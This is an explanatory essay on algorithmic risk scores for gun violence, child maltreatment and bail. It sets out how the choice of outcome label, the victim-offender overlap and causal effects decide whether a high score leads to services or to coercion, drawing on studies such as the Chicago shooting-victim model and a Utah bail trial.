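# When One Algorithmic Risk Score Can Justify Either Protection or Punishment

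## How one score comes to have two uses

A risk score is a number, computed from records about a person, that estimates how likely a specified bad outcome is. Police forces use such scores for shootings, child welfare agencies for abuse and neglect, hospitals for overdose and suicide, and prisons for reoffending. Some scores come from a paper checklist with points for each answer, and others come from a machine-learning model trained on years of case files.

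An agency that sees a high risk score has to choose how to respond. It may offer the person a job, treatment or a home visit. It may also watch, investigate or restrain the person, or push for a harsher charge. An agency can easily react either way when the person at risk of harm also seems likely to harm others.

In criminal justice, this double use is older than machine learning. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) describes how designers of risk assessments used regression, a statistical method that weighs each factor by how closely it is associated with the outcome, to find the facts that best predicted future crime. Later they added "needs", meaning facts about a person that treatment might change. Needs predicted crime less well, but they could guide the choice of treatment, so the tools now had a use beyond deciding whom to lock up. The paper calls the two purposes "prediction-oriented"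 and "reduction-oriented", terms it takes from the researchers Monahan and Skeem. The statistical method stayed the same, and a judge making a detention decision could end up reading the same form as a probation officer choosing whom to help.

### One person, one score

Daniel, a hypothetical 19-year-old, was shot last year and has been arrested twice. His city uses a model to estimate each resident's chance of being shot in the next twelve months, and Daniel's score is 9%.

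That figure is plausible. In *Incidence of and Factors Associated With Recurrent Firearm Injury*, Mueller, Cooper and colleagues (2023) followed 9,553 people who had survived a gunshot wound and come to one of four St. Louis hospitals. They estimated the risk of another firearm injury at 7% within one year and 17% within eight. Numbers like these are a rough guide to Daniel's baseline risk, the chance of the bad outcome if nobody takes new action.

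The city's analysts built the model from past cases whose outcomes they knew. They trained it to predict the outcome label, a recorded event, which here is a hospital or police record of a gunshot wound within the year. A wound that Daniel treats at home isn't recorded, so it never becomes a label. The city then picks a cut-off, the score above which it marks a person or triggers a response. If the cut-off is 5%, Daniel's score is above it, and the city puts a mark, called a flag, in his file.

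Suppose nobody acts on the flag and Daniel gets through the year unhurt. He was a false positive: a flagged person who would not have had the outcome. Had the city set its cut-off at 10%, Daniel would have had no flag, and if someone had then shot him he would have been a false negative. Neither term means that the model malfunctioned. If 9% is exactly right, about 91 of every 100 people with Daniel's score will go the year without a gunshot wound, and all 91 are false positives. (It gets murkier once somebody does act. If Daniel takes a job because of the flag and nobody shoots him, his file looks the same whether the job saved him or he was never going to be shot.)

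What the city does next can be supportive or coercive. A supportive response is help that Daniel can refuse without penalty, such as a job, a home visit or treatment. A coercive response is one that others impose on him: surveillance, investigation, restraint, arrest, a harsher charge, or a refusal to treat him. An offer of help is also coercive if Daniel is penalized for refusing it, however friendly the person making it is. An officer who comes to the door with a leaflet about job training is offering support only if Daniel can turn the offer down without penalty. If the officer writes down the refusal and a prosecutor later uses the note against Daniel, the visit was coercive.

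### At risk, and a risk

Daniel is "at risk" if he is likely to suffer harm and "a risk" if he is likely to cause it. Both can be true of one person, but they are claims about different events and have to be checked against different records. An estimate that Daniel has a 9% chance of being shot is not an estimate of his chance of shooting someone.

Still, it is easy to move from one to the other, and there is some factual basis for doing so. People who suffer crime are also more likely than others to commit it, a pattern criminologists call the victim-offender overlap. *The Meaning of the Victim–Offender Overlap for Criminological Theory and Crime Prevention* (Berg and Schreck, 2022) traces the finding to a 1958 study of homicides in Philadelphia, in which most of the murder victims had arrest records. Later research found the overlap in the general population, in many countries, among prisoners,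 and even in aggression between preschool children. It is stronger in poor neighbourhoods than in better-off ones. Berg and Schreck grant that some people are only victims and others only offenders, but they find very few factors that reliably tell the two apart.

In *The Developmental Nature of the Victim-Offender Overlap*, Beckley, Caspi and colleagues (2017) studied 2,232 British twins born in 1994 and 1995. At age 18, 29% reported having been both victims and offenders, 16% victims only, 20% offenders only and 35% neither. Their counts imply that 64% of the victims had also offended, compared with 37% of the non-victims. The correlation between victimisation and offending was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the earlier studies they cite range from 0.24 to 0.50. Both categories included less serious incidents, with online harassment counted as victimisation and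 vandalism as offending, so the figures describe ordinary teenage life more than gun violence.

The same data help explain why it is hard to separate likely victims from likely offenders with a score. Beckley and colleagues counted each child's adverse experiences, such as abuse, violence at home or an unsafe neighbourhood. The count correlated 0.27 with later victimisation and 0.26 with later offending, so as an input to a model it predicts both about equally well. Some inputs predict one outcome better than the other. Childhood delinquency, for example, correlated 0.44 with offending and 0.24 with victimisation.

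A study from Washington State is closer to Daniel's case. *Firearm-Related Hospitalization and Risk for Subsequent Violent Injury, Death, or Crime Perpetration* (Zatzick, Wang and colleagues, 2015) compared gunshot patients with patients in hospital for reasons other than injury. 2 Minute Medicine's *Firearm-related hospitalization associated with subsequent violent victimization and crime perpetration* reports the results. After some statistical adjustment, the gunshot patients returned to hospital with another firearm injury at about 21 times the rate of the comparison group, and police arrested them for violent or firearm offences at 2.7 times the rate. The first ratio is very uncertain (from 7 to 64), and the researchers could adjust only partly for things like poverty. But a hospital record of a gunshot wound raised both estimates, and it raised the estimate of being shot again by much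 more. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) studied men in a Chicago trial of the READI job programme, of whom 35% had been shot before referral and 98% had been arrested.

Maltreated children show a similar pattern. *Childhood Maltreatment and Violent Outcomes* pools 18 studies, covering 39,271 people, that recorded abuse or neglect first and violence later. The odds of later violence were 1.8 times as high for maltreated people, though results varied widely between studies. The ratio was 2.6 in samples drawn from child protection files, which cover children already known to agencies, and 1.3 in the other samples. In the nine studies that allowed a simple count, 1,690 of 11,163 maltreated people (15%) were later violent, compared with 1,164 of 20,938 others (under 6%). The paper gives these rates as 17% and 10%, which do not match the counts.

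Official statistics from England and Australia also show that many young people in the justice system have had contact with social services. In England, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Patterns of education, social care and youth offending* (2026), 38% of young people who had been cautioned or sentenced had at some point been a "child in need", the official term for a child whom social services are supporting, protecting or looking after, compared with 10% of all pupils. Among young people with a knife offence, the share was 63%. In Australia, the AIHW's *Young people under youth justice supervision* (2024) found that 65% of those under supervision had had contact with child protection in the previous ten years.

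All these figures describe the pasts of known offenders, but a score is used to predict who will offend. The Department for Education's *Education, children’s social care and offending* reports that 16% of all children in England who had ever been in need were cautioned or sentenced at some point in the data, including 5% for serious violence. Some of the offences may have come before the social care record. An agency that flagged every child in need as an offender would be wrong for 84 of every 100, even though the group accounts for a large share of offenders. Similarly, the fact that many people who shoot others have themselves been shot does not make Daniel likely to shoot anyone.

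Some evidence also suggests that scores built for offenders work badly on offenders who are also victims. *Impact of Childhood Maltreatment on Recidivism in Youth Offenders* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2015) compared a standard assessment tool's ratings with the records of 3,744 young offenders in Singapore. The ratings predicted reoffending among those with no history of maltreatment but not among those with one, who reoffended more. Only about 6% of the sample had such a history, so the failure may partly reflect small numbers.

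None of this research settles what anyone should do about a person in the overlap. In *Reconsidering the victim–offender overlap through a trauma-informed lens*, Kunst complains that researchers have neglected what the overlap means for how criminal justice responds to crime.

### From records to result

Between Daniel's past and whatever happens to him next there are six links, and somebody makes a choice at each.

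| Link | In Daniel's case | What someone chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Records | A hospital stay, two arrests, his age | Whose files go in, and how far back they reach |
| Outcome label | A recorded gunshot wound within twelve months | Which recorded event stands for the harm |
| Score | 9% | Which facts the model may use, and how it combines them |
| Cut-off | 5%, so he receives a flag | How many people to flag |
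| Response | A job offer, surveillance, or nothing | What to do, and whether he may refuse |
| Result | Another wound, an arrest, steady work, an uneventful year | Which of these anyone goes back to count |

People who will never meet Daniel usually make the choices in the first four rows, and they may have one response in mind. A city could build its model for a job programme, with a label about being shot and a cut-off that matches the number of places. A police commander could later use the same flags, without altering the model, to pick people for surveillance. Only the fifth link would change, so Daniel's score would still be 9% and would still estimate his chance of being shot.

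The records already reflect earlier choices. Each of Daniel's arrests is in the file because an officer decided to make it, and another officer might have sent him home. A score can also affect later scores. If police watch Daniel more closely because of his score, they will probably catch him at more things, and a new arrest goes into the records the city uses to compute next year's score.

The last row is easy to neglect. If the city counts only arrests, it will never find out whether the flag kept Daniel alive, and counting only gunshot wounds would miss the harm to him from a year under surveillance.

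### Who decides

The decider is whoever settles which response a flag receives. For Daniel there are six candidates.

- A written policy may fix the response in advance, for instance that an outreach worker phones everyone above 5%. The people who drafted it made the decision, perhaps years before Daniel's name came up.
- A manager may decide case by case or month by month, often according to what there is money and staff for.
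- A front-line worker, such as a police officer, nurse, social worker or outreach worker, may see the flag and use their own judgement.
- Another agency may receive the score and act on it for purposes of its own.
- A software default may settle the matter if nobody changes it. When the system sends every flag to the police queue unless a user picks something else, the person who designed that screen has decided.
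- Daniel himself decides whether to take what he is offered, provided that the response is one he can refuse.

Similar cases can be handled differently in different places partly because written policies differ. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) mentions a programme whose design varies substantially by jurisdiction, from extra sanctions or surveillance to support. A person in Daniel's position could face either, depending on where he lives.

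Several people can also use the same score in turn and disagree about it. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, and staff may change its rating if they give reasons. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) relays reports of multiple cases in which prosecutors opposed release in parole proceedings by citing the tool's original high score, even though staff who knew the prisoner had lowered it.

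Daniel's place on the list is the least secure. He has a say over a job offer but not over surveillance, which he may not even know is happening.

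## What the score is trained to predict

Daniel's 9% is an estimate of his chance of being shot because the city's analysts trained the model on gunshot wounds. They could have used the same police files to predict whether officers would arrest him for a shooting, or whether he would be involved in one as either shooter or victim. Any of the three scores might appear on a screen as "gun violence risk", and an officer or nurse who sees only that name can't tell which event the number refers to.

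### Arrest as a stand-in for shooting someone

An agency that wants to predict who will shoot someone has no good label to train on, because nobody keeps a complete record of who fired. Police have arrest records instead. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the early 2010s Chicago police made an arrest in under half of homicides and in fewer than 10% of non-fatal shootings. Some of the people they arrested had not shot anyone.

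The low arrest rate would be less of a problem if arrests were a random sample of offences. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) examined whether they are for violent crime, which earlier researchers had suggested as a fairer basis for judging risk tools. In police data on individual incidents, the chance of arrest varied with the place, the type of crime and the race of the victim and offender.

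*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) uses the term "target variable bias" for the problem that the gap between reoffending, which nobody observes directly, and recorded rearrest differs by race. Suppose police arrest 20% of the people who shoot someone in one neighbourhood and 10% in another. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will give people in the first neighbourhood twice the score for the same behaviour. Ordinary testing won't reveal this, because analysts check the scores against the next year's arrests, and the scores for both neighbourhoods will match them.

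Extra data can make a risk score worse. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives a stylised example in which a complex model beats a simple one at predicting arrest but, under some assumptions, does worse at predicting crime. This happens because a given arrest record reflects fewer offences where enforcement is heavy. If two men have three arrests each and one lives on a heavily policed street, that man has probably offended less than the other. But officers are also more likely to arrest him again, so a model that uses his address to predict arrest will give him the higher score. A model without the address would score the two men equally, which is still wrong but a smaller error.

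None of this is news to statisticians. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that many tools still count arrests or convictions for any new crime, drug offences included, and it proposes taking group membership into account explicitly when estimating risk. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* is warier of corrections, since a crude one that ignores how race, offending and arrest are related could widen the disparities. (Removal from home, a label for child welfare models, raises a similar difficulty because it too is an official decision.)

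### Two people who both score 10%

A combined label counts both victims and offenders in shootings. Chicago's police used scores trained on such labels, including the one behind the city's *Strategic Subject List*.

Consider two more hypothetical men. Tom has survived two attempts on his life and has no arrests. Ray has several arrests for gun offences, and nobody has ever shot at him. A model gives each of them a 10% chance of being involved in a shooting in the next year. Suppose the true chances behind that number look like this:

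| | Tom | Ray |
|---|---|---|
| Being shot | 9.5% | 1.5% |
| Shooting someone | 0.7% | 9.0% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Combined score | 10% | 10% |

The combined score is the first row plus the second, minus the third so that nobody counts twice. Out of 1,000 people like Tom, 95 will be shot within the year and 7 will shoot someone. Out of 1,000 people like Ray, 15 will be shot and 90 will shoot someone. If police put people like Tom under surveillance to prevent shootings, 993 of every 1,000 they watch will not shoot anyone that year. Surveillance of people like Ray would also be imprecise, since 910 of every 1,000 will not shoot anyone, but it would cover about thirteen times as many future shooters.

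Two separate scores would restore this difference and let the city set one cut-off for offering protection and another for coercive measures. They would also distinguish a third kind of person, who has a 6% chance of each event and a 2% chance of both, and therefore scores 10% on the combined label too. He may both need protection and be a danger to others, which neither the combined score nor a victim score alone would show.

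An analyst couldn't compute Ray's 9% chance of shooting someone from police files, because the files record arrests rather than everyone who shoots someone. If police arrest the shooter in one case out of ten, Ray's chance of being arrested for a shooting is about 0.9%, and his score on a label of "shot or arrested for a shooting" falls from 10% to a little over 2%. Tom's score barely changes. The model would now give Tom a score about four times Ray's, even though the two men are equally likely to be involved in a shooting.

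In a city where police solve few shootings, a label built from police records that combines shooting victims with people arrested for shootings mostly identifies victims. In the test data that Heller and colleagues used, 2,827 people were shot over 18 months and police arrested 596 for a shooting. If the researchers had combined the two groups, more than four-fifths of the people with the label would have been victims.

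People still sometimes call a group offenders when it includes victims. Wheeler (2018), in *New preprint*, describes a test of the Violent Offender Identification Directive, a police scoring tool whose weights crime analysts had set by hand. He and his co-authors scored over 200,000 people known to one police department and checked how well the tool picked out the 103 who were involved in gun violence the following year, "either as a shooter or a victim". A few lines later he calls the same people "violent gun offenders". The tool identified people involved in either role about as well as more elaborate statistical models did.

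Some researchers defend the combined label. Stearns, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Network analysis of risk factors for firearm assault*, surveyed 1,506 people aged 18 to 24 at trauma centres in Philadelphia, Flint and Seattle and counted anyone who reported committing or experiencing firearm assault or threats in the past six months. They combined victims and offenders because the two groups overlap, including in this sample. The combined label seems fair for studying which circumstances go with gun violence, such as trauma symptoms or neighbourhood violence. But over 90% of the people they counted reported being victims, so anyone using such a label to look for aggressors would mostly find people who had been attacked or threatened.

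Hospitals can track violence without relying on arrests. *Multisite External Validation of a Clinical Screening Tool for Interpersonal Firearm Violence* (Goldstick, Carter and colleagues, 2026) tested SaFETy, a four-question score for young adults in emergency departments. It used patients' own reports and medical records to identify those who had shot someone or been shot, counted as a single outcome. Within a year, 1.8% of patients with a score of 0 had the outcome, compared with 12.1% of those scoring 1 to 5 and 25.0% of those scoring 6 or more (10 of 40 people). This combined risk may be all a clinic needs if it offers every high scorer the same help, but a nurse deciding whether to warn a third party would need to know whether the patient is more likely to shoot someone or be shot.

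### A model of who will be shot

Heller and colleagues trained their model to predict only whether a person would be shot. Chicago's records of gunshot victims are much more complete than its records of shooters. Illinois requires health workers to report gunshot injuries to the police, and in surveys almost all jail inmates who had been shot said they had sought medical care. For 2018, the police counted 2,876 shooting victims, while the Gun Violence Archive, an independent group that also draws on news reports, counted 2,906.

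According to the July 2024 revision of their paper, the researchers linked 12.7 million police records from 1999 to 2019 into histories of 643,975 people. From these they built 1,411 features, which are facts about a person that a model can use. The features covered age and other demographics, past arrests, past victimisation, and the records of people connected to the person through earlier incidents. The model is a gradient boosting machine, which combines many small decision trees, each built to reduce the errors of the ones before it. The researchers trained it on earlier periods and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018, so it had no information from the period it was predicting.

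Of the 500 people with the highest scores, 83 were shot in those 18 months, or 16.6%. The rate was 0.9% among all 327,181 people in the test group and about 0.2% in the city as a whole. This is impressive for such a rare event, but 417 of the 500 were still false positives. A version with only ten features also had 83 victims in its top 500, so the added complexity helped less than one might expect.

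The model did not exaggerate the risk to Black residents, which was a concern because it was built on police data and they made up far more of the test group than of the city. The researchers checked its calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the people with a score of 10% go on to be shot. Black residents' average score was 2.2 times that of other groups. Adding up the individual predictions for Black people gives 2,209 expected victims, and the actual number was 2,438. For Hispanic people, 386 victims were expected and there were 347. Among the 4,244 people with the highest scores, a number the researchers chose to match the number of shooting victims in the city, the model predicted a rate of 11.3% for Black men, and 11.7% were shot. For the 370 Hispanic men in that group, it predicted 10.8% and the actual rate was 8.6%, a difference that could be chance. Removing race from the features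 made almost no difference.

Heller and colleagues are careful not to call this fairness. A model can be right about a group on average and still give the highest scores to the wrong members of it. A single cut-off also affects groups unequally. Of those 4,244 people, 3,868 were Black men and one was a woman, although women were 13% of the city's shooting victims.

The model scores only people with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months, and 1,417 of the 4,244 people shot in Chicago during the test period had neither. About three-quarters of the Black men who were shot had a score, compared with roughly half or fewer of the victims in other groups. If the flag leads to a job offer, the people who lose out are those who had little contact with the police, which reverses the usual complaint about police data. Most victims who had a score had a low one,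 and the 500 people with the highest scores included only 2% of everyone shot in the city.

The paper's figure of $190,900 per person is the break-even price of a hypothetical programme that halves the risk of being shot. The researchers put the social cost of a gunshot injury at $2.3 million, based on a 1998 survey of how much American adults valued preventing one. By that estimate, the 83 shootings cost about $191 million. Halving the risk would save half of that, or $190,900 for each of the 500 people. With sampling error alone, the number of victims could be anywhere from 67 to 100, so the break-even price could be anywhere from $154,000 to $230,000. The model does not show that such a programme exists.

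### Services or policing

Heller and colleagues want cities to use the predictions for services. Most people on the list will not be shot, and they think an unneeded place on a social programme is unlikely to hurt the person who gets it, whereas needless police attention can. Proactive policing usually aims to restrain future offenders, while their model predicts future victims, and they say their results give no basis for treating the two risks as interchangeable. A prediction may not meet the legal standard for a stop or an arrest, particularly because police could raise a person's score by arresting him more often. In the journal version, Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2024) write more firmly that legal, ethical and practical barriers "should prevent" the use of the predictions to target law enforcement.

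A police commander might reply that the list is useful anyway, and the paper's own appendix gives him some support. The researchers checked what else happened to the 500 people with the highest victim scores:

| Outcome within 18 months | Top 500 | Whole test group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot | 16.6% | 0.9% | 19 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 6.4% | 0.2% | over 30 |
| Reported as victim of a violent crime | 22.4% | 5.0% | 4.5 |
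| Arrested for a violent crime | 20.0% | 1.5% | 13 |

The model never used shooting arrests as its label, yet its top 500 are even more overrepresented among people arrested for shootings than among shooting victims. The same pattern holds for the top 4,244, who include 17% of the test group's victims and 27% of the people police arrested for a shooting. The victim-offender overlap probably explains some of this. Police attention may explain some too, since officers already knew these people well, and arrest data can't separate the two. The 6.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how many of the 500 shot someone. The true share could be much higher because so few shootings end in arrest, though some of the arrests may have been mistaken.

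People's own arrest histories were the best single source of information about who would be shot, and police also use them to decide whom to suspect. Future victims in the top 4,244 averaged 2.1 arrests in the previous year, compared with 0.2 for those ranked lower. A version of the model trained only on people's own arrest histories had 88 future victims in its top 500, slightly more than the full model, though the difference is well within chance. A version that used only past victimisation had 44. A detective who saw the list would therefore recognise many of the names, whatever label the analysts had chosen.

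## Why a high score does not say what to do

A city could have a perfectly accurate estimate of Daniel's chance of being shot and still not know how to respond. His 9% is a baseline risk, which assumes no new action. The score doesn't include his chance of being shot after a job offer or his chance under surveillance, and the city needs both to choose between offering him a job, surveilling him and leaving him alone.

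Sometimes a forecast is enough to decide what to do. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives the example of a person deciding whether to take an umbrella. They need only the chance of rain, because they already know what an umbrella does and that carrying one won't change the weather. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug needs to know how the patient would do with it and without it. Most responses to a flag are more like prescribing the drug, because the decision depends on what difference the response would make. One possible exception is a Los Angeles programme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them cash. If the cash is enough to keep almost anyone housed, the main task is finding the right people.

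Statisticians write Y(0) for what will happen to a person if nobody acts and Y(1) for what will happen if somebody does. These are the person's potential outcomes. Here each equals 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the effect of acting is Y(1) − Y(0). If there are several possible responses, each has its own potential outcome. Only one potential outcome happens, so nobody can observe the effect on a single person.

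### Two people at 20%

Two more hypothetical people, A and B, each have a 20% chance of being shot in the next year if nobody acts. Services, such as a job and counselling, would cut A's chance to 10%. Enforcement, meaning surveillance and frequent stops, would raise it to 22%, perhaps because he would lose the few steady things in his life. B is in a feud that a job won't settle, so services would cut his chance only to 19%, but enforcement would cut it to 12%.

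To compare the responses, suppose a shooting costs 100, services cost 2 and enforcement costs 6. The total cost of each response is its own cost plus 100 times the chance that a shooting still happens.

| Response | A's chance of being shot | A's total cost | B's chance of being shot | B's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20 | 20% | 20 |
| Services | 10% | 12 | 19% | 21 |
| Enforcement | 22% | 28 | 12% | 18 |

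A and B have the same score, but services are best for A and enforcement is best for B. For B, services are slightly worse than doing nothing, since they cost 2 and save 1. For A, enforcement would be a mistake even if it were free.

If the city can't tell the two men apart, its best choice is to offer both of them services, at a combined cost of 33, only 3 more than giving each man the right response. Enforcement for both costs 46, and giving each man the other's best response costs 49. These results depend on the numbers chosen, especially for B. If enforcement costs more than 8, the city should leave him alone. It might well cost that much if the city counts the effect of a year of surveillance on B as well as the police's time.

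### When past help hides the risk

The example assumes that 20% is the baseline risk. Many scores do not measure baseline risk accurately, because analysts train the models on records of people whom agencies have already helped, watched or locked up. Suppose that for years outreach workers visited every man like Daniel and kept many of them from being shot. The records will show that few of these men were shot, so the model will give Daniel a low score. The city may then cancel the visits that were preventing the shootings.

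Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, looked for this problem in over 30,000 calls to the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome label was another referral within six months. They trained one model on all the calls, as is usual, and a second only on calls that the county had not investigated, to estimate what happens without an investigation. By their estimates, the usual model understated the baseline risk. It also gave more high scores to calls that staff had screened out than to cases in which social workers later removed a child from home.

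The county was investigating about half of its calls. At that rate, the usual model would have screened out nearly half of the cases that ended in removal, while the second model would have selected 73% of them for investigation. This comparison treats social workers' decisions as a guide to the true risk, which is debatable. The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the decision to investigate and the later outcome. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption but think it may be reasonable here because call screeners rely mostly on information in the records.

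A score can also overstate risk because its training data come from before a reform. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* uses other researchers' term "zombie predictions" for such scores. For example, a court might start offering defendants services that reduce rearrests while its judges still use a score trained on earlier cases.

### Four groups behind one number

Suppose the baseline estimate is sound. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sorts people into four groups by both potential outcomes, with and without the action. Its setting is bail, where the action is to require cash and the bad outcome is a new arrest, but the same groups apply to any action and any harm. The table uses them for services offered to people like A, and its last two columns show two ways such people might divide among the groups.

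| Group | Without services | With services | First mix | Second mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not shot | Not shot | 80% | 70% |
| Preventable | Shot | Not shot | 10% | 20% |
| Backlash | Not shot | Shot | 0% | 10% |
| Hopeless | Shot | Shot | 10% | 0% |

The baseline risk is the preventable share plus the hopeless share, so a high score could mark people whom the response would save or people for whom it would do nothing. "Hopeless" means only that this particular response would fail. Other measures might prevent most of the shootings among people like B that services can't.

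In both mixes, 20% of people are shot without services and 10% with them. But in the first mix services harm nobody, while in the second they save 20 people in every 100 from being shot and cause 10 others to be shot. Even a huge randomised trial could not show which mix is right, because nobody in it can be observed both with and without services. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) cites a constructed medical example in which a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but harms some of the men and none of the women.

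### The triage score

Imai and colleagues define a triage score as a function that uses what an agency knows about a person to calculate the probability that the person belongs to each of the four groups. With more than two decisions or outcomes, there are more groups, one for each possible combination of outcomes. Somebody must then give each decision a utility for each group, which is a number for how good or bad the result is. The best decision has the highest average utility after weighting each group by its probability.

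A conventional risk score is a special case of this scheme in which the utility of a decision depends only on what would have happened without action. Cash bail that prevents an arrest then has the same utility as cash bail that fails to prevent one.

The trouble is that nobody can learn the four probabilities from data without further assumptions, as the two mixes show. Imai and colleagues get around this by restricting the utilities. They require them to be additive:

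$$u(d, \mathbf{y}) = u^{d}_{y_d} + \sum_{d' \neq d} \tilde{u}^{d'}_{y_{d'}}$$

Here *d* is the decision taken and **y** lists the person's outcomes under every available decision. The first term is the utility of taking *d* and getting the resulting outcome. Each term in the sum accounts for what would have happened under an option not taken, *d′*. These terms can represent regret, such as regret at detaining a person who would have stayed out of trouble if released. The formula does not allow a term that depends on two outcomes jointly.

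For B, enforcement has a loss of 18 and doing nothing has a loss of 20. Suppose the city also counts a regret of 5 whenever it uses enforcement on someone who would not have been shot anyway. This applies to 80% of people like B, so the loss from enforcement rises by 4 to 22, and leaving him alone becomes the better choice.

The city can make this calculation without seeing the same person under two decisions. It needs the share of people like B who are shot when nobody acts and the share who are shot under enforcement. It can estimate each share from a different group of similar people, because each term in the formula involves only one potential outcome and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This works only if some people of each kind received each response and no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of response and the outcome. A randomised trial meets the second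 condition by design.

Koch and Imai proved that, under these conditions, additive utilities are the only ones that always allow such estimates. That excludes some common moral views. A doctor who thinks it worse to kill a patient with a treatment than to fail to save one by withholding it would give extra weight to the backlash group. With an extra penalty of 50 for each backlash case, the loss from giving A services would be 12 under the first mix and 17 under the second, and no data could show which figure is right. A judge also can't give extra weight to crimes that supervision would have prevented among released people, because that requires knowing what the same person would have done under both decisions.

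When there are only two options, additive regret adds less than it seems to. In B's case, replacing the regret of 5 with a bonus of 5 for leaving alone someone who then isn't shot gives the same ranking. With the bonus, the loss is 16 for doing nothing and 18 for enforcement. The gap is still 2, and the bonus depends only on what actually happens.

Koch and Imai show that this translation can fail with three or more options. Their example is a judge who can release, supervise or detain a defendant, and who regrets detention more than supervision if release would have been fine. The regret then depends on both the option taken and the option passed over. (The formula above gives an unused option the same weight whatever the judge does instead, so it translates in the same way however many options there are. Koch and Imai's version is more general.)

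### Judges and bail in Utah

Imai and colleagues applied the framework to their own randomised trial in four Utah counties. The score was the Public Safety Assessment, which uses a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history to rate the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. Local rules convert the ratings into a recommendation. Judges made the first bail decision without a hearing, using paper files that held the charges and the arresting officer's sworn statement. For a random half of defendants, the files also included the score and the recommendation.

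The researchers had 9,855 cases and analysed only each person's first arrest. The judges were much harsher than the recommendations. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation to release without it in 52.7% of all cases decided without the score and 46.1% of those decided with it. Among only the cases with a release recommendation, judges required cash in about 80% when they couldn't see the recommendation and about 72% when they could. Whether or not they saw the score, judges released someone without bail against the recommendation in only about 5% of all cases.

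Among defendants recommended for release in the group without the score, police rearrested 9.8% of those the judge also chose to release and 14.0% of those who had to post cash. The judges may have picked out riskier people, or the bail may have made people's prospects worse. The raw rates can't distinguish these explanations, so the gap doesn't prove that the judges showed good judgement.

The researchers therefore estimated outcomes under both decisions and tried many sets of utilities. They fixed the loss from a rearrest after release at 1. They then varied the loss from imposing bail and the loss from a rearrest after bail, each between 0 and 1, and the regret for imposing bail on someone who would not have been rearrested without it.

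As the researchers assigned more harm to bail itself, showing judges the score was better than withholding it under more combinations of the other values, because judges who saw it imposed bail less often. Adding a small amount of regret for unnecessary bail generally had the same effect. The effect tapered off as that regret increased, partly because the researchers had tied it to regret for releasing people whom bail would have kept from rearrest. For some values, the researchers could not tell from the data whether judges did better with the score or without it.

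They also computed the best decision tree of at most two steps for each set of utilities. In their set-up, the risk-score approach amounts to giving no weight to bad outcomes that happen after bail. Dropping that restriction sometimes changed the best rule a great deal. For missed court dates with a small regret, for example, the best rule imposed bail much less often once the utilities also penalized missed dates after bail.

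This is good evidence that the choice of utilities can change the answer, and weaker evidence about which answer is right. The trial randomised who saw the score but not bail, so the estimates of bail's effects assume that the researchers had all the information the judges had. This included the officers' statements, which the researchers summarised with the help of a language model. The assumption is unusually plausible because there was no hearing where a judge could have learned anything else. The analysis also reduced four possible decisions to two, so other utilities without regret terms could have produced the same rankings.

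Imai and colleagues state that they do not develop a triage score for any setting or discuss how to develop one. A court that wanted such a score would first have to agree on the utilities.

### From prediction to intervention

The complaint behind the triage score predates it. In 2017, *Interventions over Predictions* argued that a court can use a score built on fixed facts, such as past arrests, to decide whom not to release, but that the score gives little guidance on what would help. Adding changeable facts doesn't solve the problem, because they can predict crime without causing it.

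The paper uses an example from the researchers Prins and Reich. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood causes more rearrests and also makes residents resent the police. Resentment will then predict rearrest, and a regression will make it look like something to treat. A counselling programme that removed the resentment wouldn't change the policing, so it wouldn't reduce rearrests.

The paper proposed that analysts stop using machine learning to predict individual crime and instead use it to find promising ideas for interventions, then test them, in randomised trials where possible. Few agencies were doing this. The paper cited a survey in which only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice programmes in the United States had used randomised experiments.

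*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) accepts much of this criticism but doesn't reject prediction. It compares two rules for deciding when an agency acts. Under targeting by risk, the agency acts when the average harm without a response, Y(0), is above a cut-off among people with the same records. Under targeting by effect, it acts when the average harm the response prevents, Y(0) minus Y(1), is above a cut-off. The rules select the same people only if the response most helps the people at highest risk, and an agency can check whether it does.

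One of the paper's two cases is Cook County, which includes Chicago. For a time, the county recommended supervised release, which in practice meant electronic monitoring, for defendants above a risk cut-off. On average, monitoring seemed to prevent somewhat more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants than among lower-risk ones, so the cut-off had some basis. But the estimated effects were larger for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black and Hispanic ones, so two people with the same score could not be expected to benefit equally. According to the paper, these estimates are too rough to base a policy on. The paper also argues that officials who want to supervise riskier people more closely should defend that on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

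The other case is a programme that scored recipients of unemployment benefits from 1 to 20 by how long they would probably stay on benefits. Those with high scores had to attend job training and other services. The predictions were better than those of earlier models elsewhere, but predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

### Ranking people by risk or by effect

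Ranking people by risk can be worse than not ranking them at all. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, analysed experiments with over 53,000 community college students in New York who had not yet renewed their applications for federal financial aid. Text and email reminders raised the share who filed on time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

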